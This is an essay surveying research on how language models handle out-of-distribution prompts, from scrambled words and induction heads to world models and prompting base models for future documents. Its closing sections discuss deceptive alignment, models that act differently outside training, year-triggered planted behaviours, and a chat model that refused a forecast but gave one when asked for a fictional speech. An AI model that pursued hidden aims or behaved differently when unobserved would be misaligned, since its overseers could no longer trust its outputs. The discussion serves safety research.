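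### Scrambled letters

Scrambled words have a tiny probability instead of zero because people can type them, but they break into similar fragments. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled sentences from news stories too recent for the models to have memorised. One sentence began "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters", which became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". The models had to restore each sentence, or answer a question using the scrambled version as evidence.

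When the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, the five best models did about equally well. When every letter could move, GPT-4 still removed at least 95% of the errors, measured in single-letter edits, while the others did much worse. On the questions, GPT-4 scored 87.8% with every word scrambled, on a scale where 0% is accuracy with random letters in place of the evidence and 100% is accuracy with the original text. On mathematical word problems, complete scrambling lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

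Memorizing particular misspellings can't explain GPT-4's results. In the same example, "Tournament" became "ermtnoTuna", which is one of about 1.8 million possible orders of its letters. Cao and colleagues suggest that the skill might come from training on text with many errors, from training on repairing damaged text, or just from scale. They couldn't test these explanations because they had no access to GPT-4's weights or training data.

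The other models' decline fits the nearest-task view, since real typos rarely move a word's first letter, and the models did worse as the scrambling became less like ordinary typos. GPT-4's steady performance looks more as if it applies a general rule that letter order doesn't matter. But GPT-4 was instruction-tuned, and the test asked it to restore or use the text, not to continue it. If base models treat strange fragments as bad spelling, they should tend to continue a scrambled passage with more scrambled words, even when they can read it.

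*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) explains why scrambled words are easier to identify than they look. It used a large collection of British English to count how often different words become identical once their letters are sorted, as "form" and "from" do. Such collisions are fairly rare, and the words usually have quite different meanings, so the context shows which one fits. BERT almost always chose correctly. A scrambled word therefore keeps nearly all the information needed to identify it, unlike a word in a cipher with a secret table.

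*Word Form Matters* (2025) studied how models recover the meaning of scrambled words by comparing a model's internal representations of the scrambled word and the original at each layer. With light scrambling, the two representations became almost the same. When the scrambling was heavier, the model directed more of its attention to the word's own pieces in every layer.

### Copying random tokens

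If each token in a string is chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no predictor can have an average loss below $\ln 50{,}000\approx10.8$ nats per token. But if the string then repeats, a predictor that detects the repetition can bring its loss on the second copy close to zero. A model that relied only on overall token frequencies would have an average loss above 10.8 on both copies, because it would assign most of its probability to common tokens, and most of the random ones are rare.

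Transformers can use the repetition because of induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 models trained on next-token prediction. An induction head is an attention head that follows the rule

$$[A][B]\dots[A]\rightarrow[B].$$

If A came before B earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A.

Suppose that a random string contains "fox seven" and that "fox" has just appeared again. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "seven" records that "fox" came before. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "seven". The procedure would work the same way with any other pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues point out that induction heads can therefore work outside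 the training distribution, as long as the early part of a text is representative of the later part.

Induction heads appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models normally show neither change, because induction needs heads in two layers. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could match a token by the one before it, one-layer models improved too. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit of a longer context. For large models, the evidence that induction heads produce this benefit is mostly correlational.

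The rule is sometimes wrong. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before it is followed by "Potter", and the models became worse at predicting "Potter" as the heads formed. Training still favours the heads because names and phrases often recur.

This result fits both the simplicity view and the nearest-task view. The copying rule is short and applies to any tokens, but copying a repeated phrase is also one of the most familiar tasks in ordinary text. The result is evidence against the idea that a model can use only the combinations of tokens it has seen. But the copying also has limits that a preference for simple rules wouldn't predict. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested models with 1.7 billion weights on repeated random sequences. Ordinary models became less accurate as the distance between the copies grew, even within the length of text they had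 trained on, while models with a built-in copying component were almost perfect at every length. The rule is the same at every distance, so the ordinary models had learned only an approximation of it.

Models use a partly separate mechanism to copy meaningful text. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that some attention heads copy whole words by meaning, while others copy token by token. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Copying nonsense depends on the token-level heads alone, because nonsense has no meaning to paraphrase.

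### One word repeated many times

The simplest continuation of a thousand copies of "the" is another "the", which the induction rule also predicts. Yet some models eventually stop repeating and write unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how a transformer recognises the start of a text.

Many transformers give the first token a very large share of their attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and models need it to write fluently. In the base model Llama 2, heads in the first layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. But a token can't attend to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. The heads' output for it therefore differs from their output for every other token, which marks it as the first. A few neurons in an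 early layer respond to this difference by adding very large values to the token's representation, and these values cause heads in later layers to attend to it.

A long run of one word produces the same mark. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token so far. Suppose that $k$ other tokens come before the run and that each receives at most $w$ times as much weight as any copy of the repeated word. After $n$ copies, the other tokens' share of the average is at most

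$$\frac{kw}{kw+n}.$$

With the invented values $k=10$ and $w=20$, the limit is 80% after 50 copies, 17% after 1,000 and 2% after 10,000. In the first layer, all the copies contribute the same vector because position affects only the weights. The average therefore approaches that vector, which is also the output for the word alone at the start of a text. The later layers then process the repeated words as they would a first token.

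Yona and colleagues supported this explanation by switching off these neurons, which greatly reduced the large values for both the first token and the repeated ones. In the examples they present, holding one such neuron at its ordinary level stopped the model from producing unrelated text, and it barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. They found similar neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral, although the number of repeats needed varied from hundreds to thousands.

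This is evidence against the strong form of the simplicity view, since the models abandon the most obvious rule for architectural reasons. It fits the common-text view better. As the run grows, the earlier part of the prompt loses its influence, and we might expect a model that has lost its context to write text that could open any document. In one example, Llama 1 stops repeating "poem" and writes a bland passage about the United States in the nineteenth century. The internal signals are unusually strong here, so the mechanism differs from the one that Kang and colleagues found in image networks, where unfamiliar inputs produced unusually weak signals.

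Prompts of this kind can also make a model output text it memorised in training, and Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear how the sinks lead to this. Not every repeated word creates attention sinks. In Llama 2, repeating "dust" created none.

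## Tasks and situations the training text never described

A prompt can be new because of what it asks for, even if its words and spelling are ordinary. Such prompts are hard to study in modern models, because web text describes almost any task an experimenter is likely to think of. One solution is to train a model only on old text.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a base model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. No programming language existed then, so Python code is extremely unlikely under the intended training distribution. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Both base models are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under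 the project's account, talkie-lm.

The researchers tested pairs of models of increasing scale, one trained on old text and the other on modern text, on a set of Python problems called HumanEval. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model must write the rest. The prompt also contained randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The score was the share of problems a model would solve at least once in 100 attempts.

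The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every program they got right was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example.

In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the line that shifts the letters and changed "+ 5" to "- 5". Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since people wrote about codes and subtraction long before 1931. But induction heads make copying easy, and talkie could have made the right change by luck in 100 attempts. A model that made it only 3% of the time would still have a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once ($1-0.97^{100}\approx0.95$). Comparing how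 often talkie made this change with how often it made other equally small ones would give better evidence.

The low scores are also weak evidence against the simplicity view, because a few example functions don't determine the whole of Python. If a solution needs a built-in function that none of the examples uses, a model can't infer that function's name from them. Poor data may also explain some of the gap. Software transcribed the old pages from scans, and in a controlled experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions performed 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. On standard benchmarks, talkie did worse than its twin overall, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding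 and arithmetic.

The researchers measured how unfamiliar later events were to talkie by calculating its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. The loss per byte rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of the rise may come from differences in subject matter, because a description full of unusual names is hard to predict whatever the date. The modern twin's loss on the same descriptions would help separate the two effects.

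Some later facts got into the training text. Documents can carry the wrong date, and old books can have modern introductions. The researchers filtered the text for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The 13-billion-weight model has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The researchers' claim that such models are free of contamination "by construction" is therefore too strong. Talkie probably didn't learn much Python from leaked text, though, given how little Python it can write.

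Other models trained on historical text include Ranke-4B, Mr. Chatterbox and Machina Mirabilis. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a successor comparable to GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. A larger model could show whether the correct programs ever go beyond one line or a small edit.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another approach is to keep a familiar task and change one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks, including addition in unusual number bases. Addition in base 9 works like ordinary addition, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column carries at nine instead of ten. So 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over.

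A model could fail at such a task because it misunderstood or ignored the instruction, so the researchers added an easier question to each task to check comprehension. For addition, they asked which number comes next in the given base. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with two-digit numbers.

| Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a request for steps | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
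| With written steps | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| With written steps and 16 solved examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Comprehension check | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

Without solved examples, GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are much more common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Exposure to a base therefore seems to have mattered more than its similarity to base 10.

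With 16 solved examples in the prompt, the gap between GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 and base 10 fell from about 60 points to 12, so the model could usually do the altered task once it had been shown how. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the examples didn't close the gap and that the gains levelled off. A single example raised accuracy in base 8 to 97.3% but lowered it in base 11 from 56.5% to 25.7%, possibly because base 11 needs a letter as an extra digit.

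They also suggest that GPT-4 had memorized ordinary sums, because its accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 as the numbers got longer. With four digits, it scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. The slower fall is weak evidence of memorization, because if errors in different columns were independent, doubling the number of digits would square the accuracy. Going from two digits to four would then lower accuracy from 38.6% to 14.9% in base 9, close to the observed 14.6%, but only from 98.2% to 96.4% in base 10.

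GPT-4 also did worse on the other altered tasks. When it had to predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. In the card game SET, reversing the rule for one of the four attributes lowered its accuracy from 100% to 61%. On a task about the locations of objects, GPT-4 scored 98% with normal compass directions, 71% with north and south swapped, and 9% with the whole compass rotated, although it passed the comprehension check every time in the rotated version. Wu and colleagues point out that the vertical axis runs downwards in some drawing software, so the swap of north and south may have been familiar.

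Some altered tasks may be inherently harder than the originals, as base 11 arguably is because it has an extra digit. The researchers hypothesize that people could adapt if they had enough time. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, date from 2023, and they left out open models because these didn't follow instructions well enough. The results are therefore weak evidence about base models or current systems. o1's results on rare tasks suggest that training models to reason has narrowed similar gaps.

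### Chess positions outside the training games

In one altered task, the knights and bishops swapped starting positions on a chessboard, and GPT-4 had to classify four-move openings as legal or illegal. It was right 87.8% of the time with the normal starting position and 53.6% with the altered one, where guessing would score 50%. Yet it always correctly identified where the knights and bishops now started.

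*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to imitate chess moves reliably followed the rules in positions very different from its training data. It only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and Horde, which replaces one side's army with a mass of pawns. Against players on the website Lichess, however, it played Chess960 nearly as well as standard chess.

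The two results differ partly because the tasks were different. GPT-4 had to work out the position from a list of moves, while the chess model presumably received the position directly. The chess model was also trained only on chess.

The legal moves are good evidence that the model learned rules it could apply in new positions. A bishop moves the same way wherever it started, and in the training games it moves among many arrangements of other pieces. The result also fits a loose version of the nearest-task view, because a strange position can still contain a familiar open diagonal. Good strategy depends more on the whole position, so it is a harder test of whether the model can combine what it knows.

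### Taxi routes and detours

A model that sees only a list of moves has to keep track of its position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how well transformers do this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their map. They wrote each ride as a starting point, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. They trained the transformers from scratch on next-token prediction, so these are base models.

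One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three almost always chose a legal direction. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal direction from which it could still reach the destination. The table shows the share of rides that were valid.

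| Training routes | No detours | 1% per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first model probably failed on nearly every ride with even one detour. Its training routes average about 38 steps (120 million tokens divided by 2.9 million routes, minus the starting point, destination and end marker). With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about 68% of rides that long would have no detour ($0.99^{38}\approx0.68$), and the model completed 69% of rides.

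A route with a detour is a prompt like "abaa" for the first model, because a shortest route never contains a wrong turn. Most detours were familiar to the third model, because random walks contain wrong turns of every kind. But the model still completed only 51% of rides when the researchers forced it to take its least likely legal direction 75% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect-4 to explain how a model can predict well without tracking the state of the game. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space is a legal move. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Legal moves are therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the board.

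A stricter test gives the model two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. A model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers to cross the streets in their way. Real routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so the researchers concluded that the model's implied map of the city was incoherent.

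Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*, which examines the internal activity of the same random-walk model. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activity to represent a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the right move for the new location, compared with 8% for edits that used random intersections. This shows that the model uses its representation of position to choose moves.

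According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's location. It represents intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its internal space. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, another intersection's signal can become dominant, and the model may choose a direction of travel that is legal there but not where the taxi really is. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal directions of travel tend to have similar representations.

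The signal was weakest late in rides that were still far from their destination, a situation that training almost never included. The taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination in 0.1% of training situations, but in 5.4% of the situations used to draw the map. Kang and colleagues found that signals in image networks also weakened on unfamiliar inputs. There the output moved towards an average prediction, whereas here it can move towards a specific wrong location.

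Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in their detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Some of the model's failures therefore happen because it loses track of its position, but most of the detour failures remained. Their defence doesn't extend to the shortest-route model, where they could read the position with at least 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections.

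### Planets and the law of gravity

Training a model further on a small new task can also show which rule it extends. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes such a test of a transformer with 109 million weights. The researchers trained it to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

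$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the model had learned to represent planets by their masses, positions and velocities, a few examples should have been enough.

After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

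That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's mass. The transformer saw only positions, so it had little information about the strength of the force. But it could have learned that the force weakens with distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

A model can predict orbits without representing force. Kepler described orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them, and a predictor can fit an ellipse to past positions and continue along it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, show that details of the set-up can determine which method a transformer learns. They first found a problem with the original model's 7,000 tokens for each coordinate. Neighbouring positions started with unrelated vectors, and even after training, those vectors reflected the true positions only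 roughly.

They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves and varied how many past positions each model could use. They checked how accurately they could read the shape of the orbit and the force from each model's internal activity. With 100 past positions, the shape was almost perfectly readable and the force less so. With only two, the reverse was true.

There is a simple reason for this. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the laws of motion give

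$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_t,$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\vec a_t$ is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model that sees only two positions therefore has to estimate something close to the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead, and these models predicted later positions more accurately.

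Here too, two rules fit the training data, and a design choice determines which one the network learns. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would handle unfamiliar situations better. A comet that passes the sun once and never returns would be a good test, because it obeys the same law of gravity but doesn't follow an ellipse. The models in this study predict continuous coordinates instead of tokens, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

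### Combining rules or matching the nearest task

These studies suggest that a rule carries over best when the training data shows it operating separately from other regularities. A bishop moves by the same rules in good and bad positions. But in data made up of shortest routes, every legal direction is also an efficient one, so a model can predict directions without learning where the streets are. Random walks also include legal directions that are inefficient, and the model trained on them handled detours far better. Qin and colleagues found that varied sentences similarly led models to apply a grammatical rule to new structures.

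Success on a new combination doesn't show whether the model combined separate rules or adapted a similar example. The model's errors can be more informative than its accuracy alone. If GPT-4 treats base 9 as base 10, it should give 62 for 27 + 35, whereas a model that applies the right rule unreliably should make a wider range of mistakes.

Measuring the parts separately would also help, because a model that combines rules should succeed about as often as its skill at each part implies. GPT-4 correctly named the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases and was nearly perfect at ordinary addition. If it also carried correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it should have got at least 81% of two-digit sums right, since each needs at most two carries. It scored 38.6% without examples and 88.4% with 16 examples. The estimate is rough, because naming the next number is easier than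 carrying in a sum. But it suggests that GPT-4 had most of the necessary skills and didn't combine them reliably until the prompt included examples.

Base models such as talkie and its modern twin would allow a cleaner test. Python is new only to talkie, so researchers could instead give both models examples in an invented programming language. Its rules could make Python habits produce specific wrong answers, for instance by counting list positions from 1. If the twin matches each problem to the nearest familiar task, it should make those errors even when the examples clearly show the new rule. If it can combine that rule with what it knows about programming, it should keep most of its advantage over talkie.

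## Asking a predictor for documents that could not have existed

A user can get useful work from a base model by giving it the opening of a document they want to read, such as a paper that solves an open problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this into a proposal for using powerful language models safely. Its main example is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The user writes the title and first lines of a paper, and the model predicts what capable human researchers would have written next.

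Prompts for documents that could not have existed are out of distribution by construction. No corpus collected today contains a paper written in 2060, and if the paper were already on the web, the user could read it there. The more the paper would add to what people know, the less likely it is that the training text contained anything similar.

The wording of the opening can greatly change the result. Hubinger and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and its output began with a statement that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is a research group) to the heading, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution but contained none. This is a reasonable prediction of how such a report would begin.

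### What the proposal assumes

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that low training loss is not enough for this plan to work. If all they knew about a model was that it had been trained to predict, they write, it "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution". They therefore assume that the model represents hidden facts about the world, as well as the process that turns events into web pages and then into training text, which they call the model's camera. Given a prompt, such a model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced it, and predicts the rest of the document from those states. They find this assumption plausible for current models but don't claim to have shown that it holds.

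Even on this assumption, the response to a future date depends on how the model represents its camera. Some web pages already carry the date 2060, because people write fiction and make typing errors. Suppose that one page in 10 million falsely presents itself as a paper from 2060. (The numbers here are invented.) A predictor whose camera stops at the end of its training data must treat the prompt as one of these fakes. Another predictor might allow a chance of 1 in 1,000 that the page comes from a later collection, in which 1% of pages are real papers from 2060. For that predictor, the odds that the paper is real are

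$$\frac{0.001\times0.01}{10^{-7}}=100.$$

If the predictor allowed only one chance in a million, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of a fake. The training text contains no pages from a later collection, so it can't determine which of these predictors a developer gets.

### Four expectations for a paper from 2060

A prompt might contain the date 12 March 2060, a title about controlling advanced AI, and the word "Abstract". If training does not determine how a model responds, models with the same loss could continue the prompt differently, and a new random seed might change the result.

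Given a request for a paper from 2040, a model that falls back on common text should write a generic abstract about a novel method that outperforms earlier ones. If the model instead treats the request as the most similar familiar task, it should write a present-day paper with a future date, or perhaps science fiction. In that case, changing the date to 2060 should make little difference.

If the model extends the simplest rule that fits, the text should change steadily with the date, following the trends of earlier decades. But it is unclear which rule is simplest. The word "neural" became much more common in abstracts on language processing after 2013, and its share can't keep rising for another 34 years. It is also a simple rule that papers stop changing after the last date in the training data.

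### What models do with future dates

Hubinger and colleagues think the models they tried mostly wrote from the standpoint of the present. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the real present even when asked for a text from a later date. They also had an instruction-tuned model judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers removed an example in which a future date had seemed to improve the output, because further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

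van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured models' sense of the date more systematically. They gave 13 base models the words "In [year] there" and looked for the first year after which "is", "are" or "will" was more probable than "was" or "were". This year fell within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. When they asked base models for the current year directly, the answers were much less consistent. For one small model, OLMo2-1B, ten differently worded prompts gave an average of 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction tuning, all ten gave 2023.

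They then tried to change the year that tuned versions of the same model treated as the present. Giving a current year in the prompt changed the year the models stated in up to 94.6% of 351 cases, but their verb tenses matched the new year in only 1.7%. With the year set to 2058, for instance, a model should write "In 2045 there was", but it still treated 2045 as the future. The table shows the year at which the verbs changed tense.

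| Target year | Year given in the prompt | Fine-tuning on text with shifted years | Direct editing of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

The weight edits that changed the verbs left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Larger models from other families did somewhat better when the prompt gave a year, but the best matched the verbs to that year in only 53.3% of cases. A model can therefore use a new date and still write like someone living in its training period. This supports the idea that it would produce a present-day paper with a changed date, although the study tested single sentences, not whole documents.

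Models also succeed only partly at the reverse request, which is to answer as if later events had not happened yet. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports both successes and limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved results by having the model recall relevant knowledge before answering. The gains were largest when the question was causally related to the later knowledge but did not ask about it directly.

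### Whether models extend trends

Pham and Cunningham (2024) came close to testing the proposal in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, though they used chat models despite the title. In mid-2023 they asked ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2021, about events of 2022. It refused to forecast monthly inflation when asked directly. But when they asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, the head of the US central bank, gives a speech in October 2022, GPT-4 supplied figures for every month. On average, these were closer to what consumers had expected at the time than to actual inflation.

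In another run, the researchers first told the model about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its inflation forecasts were lower and less accurate than without this information, though a predictor that infers the state of the world from its prompt should have made better ones.

Forecasts of research are harder to score. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent papers in a field and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue over roughly the next four months. When GPT-4.1 worked from a short summary of the field, at least one of its ideas matched a later paper in 75.6% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 94.9%, but its forecasts were also broader, and broad forecasts match more papers. A high hit rate can therefore come from generic text as well as from a real grasp of trends.

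*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test. It gave models the main works that a real later paper built on and asked them to write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 scored 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 10, where a paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10. Submitting one of the earlier works instead scored 4.31, so GPT-5 added something, but not much. When the researchers chained several models together to simulate a year of research, the resulting papers were less varied and less novel than the real ones. This is consistent with the common-text view, and also with the nearest-task view if the models mostly rearranged existing papers.

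An older experiment suggests that a model trained in the ordinary way can fail to use a trend in its training data. In *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, Li and Flanigan (2024) trained GPT-2 further on abstracts from 2003 to 2019 and tested it on abstracts from 2021. They also built versions with a component that tracks how each word's use changes from year to year and adjusts its probability. The best of these had a perplexity of 19.81, compared with 21.06 for the best plain version. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss in nats, so the gain is $\ln(21.06/19.81)$, or about 0.06 nats per token. The plain versions treated all years alike, so a model trained on clearly dated text might have picked up some of the trend without the added component.

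None of these studies extends more than a few years ahead. A model that reproduces next year's vocabulary may not predict anything useful about 2060.

### Predictors that have another aim

A more serious possibility than useless output is that the system has some aim other than prediction. It might predict well only because good predictions keep the developers from changing or discarding it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "deceptive alignment" for this kind of behaviour, in which a system earns high rewards mainly as a means to something else.

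A system with an aim besides prediction could give the same probabilities on every training document as one that only predicts, so the two would have the same training loss, like the balancing and stopping models of $a^nb^n$. They could still differ when asked for a safety paper from 2060. The system that only predicts would write its best guess at the paper, while the other might write whatever advice served its aim. The user would have no real paper to compare with either.

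Hubinger and colleagues argue that inductive bias probably favours the simple predictor. Both systems need a detailed model of the world to predict well, so describing the world takes roughly the same number of bits for each. The comparison therefore depends on how many extra bits each needs for its aim and for turning its knowledge into output. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a system's odds, and more training text doesn't change those odds if both systems fit it equally well. "Predict the next token" is a short aim, but "satisfy human preferences" takes many bits to describe even with perfect knowledge of the world, so a system trained for the latter could save more bits by having a simpler aim instead. Training on text prediction also puts little pressure on a model to learn about its own place in the world, and the loss on each token doesn't reward sacrificing accuracy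 now to gain something later.

They also give the main counterargument. A predictor has to encode its camera, including how the camera would work in situations absent from training. A system with another aim needn't store this, because it can work out during use which output serves that aim. It does need a way to measure its own success, so the outcome depends on whether the camera or that measure has the shorter description. Nobody has measured the two lengths, and as with "green" and "grue", they depend on the language of description.

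Simplicity may not settle the question either, because a model that predicts people's writing needs some ability to represent long-term plans. Hubinger and colleagues warn that further training, especially reinforcement learning, could lead the system to use this ability for its own ends. If so, a low-risk base model could still become a riskier chatbot.

These arguments rest on reasoning about description length, and the experimental evidence for them is indirect. Mingard and colleagues found a strong preference for simple functions in networks with seven input bits, but those networks had no aims. Some of the small transformers trained on parentheses used one rule on familiar strings and another on unfamiliar ones, so a network can learn to switch rules without anyone intending it. van Adrichem and colleagues cite work on models with planted behaviours that appear when someone changes the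 current year. Those models show that a network can contain a hidden condition, but they don't show that next-token training would produce one. Similarly, adversarial training on $a^nb^n$ didn't show what ordinary training would do.

To behave differently outside training, a system would also have to recognise that it was outside training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports, in a later revision, that GPT-4 could tell which articles were newer than its pretraining data even without dates, from clues such as someone having changed jobs. A system would need this ability to become dangerous only outside training, but the ability is far from sufficient for that, and it would also help an ordinary predictor predict text.

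### When a pure predictor is still dangerous

A system that aims only to predict could also produce harmful text if the most probable author of the requested document were a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were most likely people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. A prompt for an extraordinary paper could shift the prediction in the same way. If AI systems wrote one paper in 1,000, but were 10,000 times as likely as people to write one this good (again invented numbers), the odds would be about 10 to 1 that an AI wrote it.

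GPT-3.5 produced a mild example of this when it completed an essay on the future of AI and then added that "an AI writer" had written it. The model was instruction-tuned, so the line may reflect its later training. The danger also grows as the date in the prompt gets later, since a predictor may predict more powerful AI systems for 2060 than for today. Hubinger and colleagues concede that, without a remedy, the method would work only if the future was going to be safe anyway.

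### The assistant prompt of 2021

In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave base models a long prompt of invented conversations between people and a helpful, honest AI assistant, and the models had to predict what the assistant would say next. Very few real transcripts of that kind existed at the time.

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that this left the assistant's character badly underspecified. The examples showed a polite helper but gave little idea of who it was or what it wanted, and the training text contained no real example of such an assistant. Later models had more information because their training text included accounts of earlier assistants. On this reading, models fill in the missing character partly from descriptions of AI systems, including stories about dangerous ones.

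Evan Hubinger replied that he agreed with almost everything in the essay except the idea that discussing future alignment problems has a substantial effect on models. Another reply to nostalgebraist points out that many possible characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave well throughout training, and suggests that the training text affects which of them results. This is the same problem as that of the two predictors, but with characters. Another commenter on *the void* advises against having the assistant think of itself as a next-token predictor, since its behaviour would then depend on a prediction of its own behaviour. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the same difficulty, noting that any output is a correct prediction if a model is predicting its own output.

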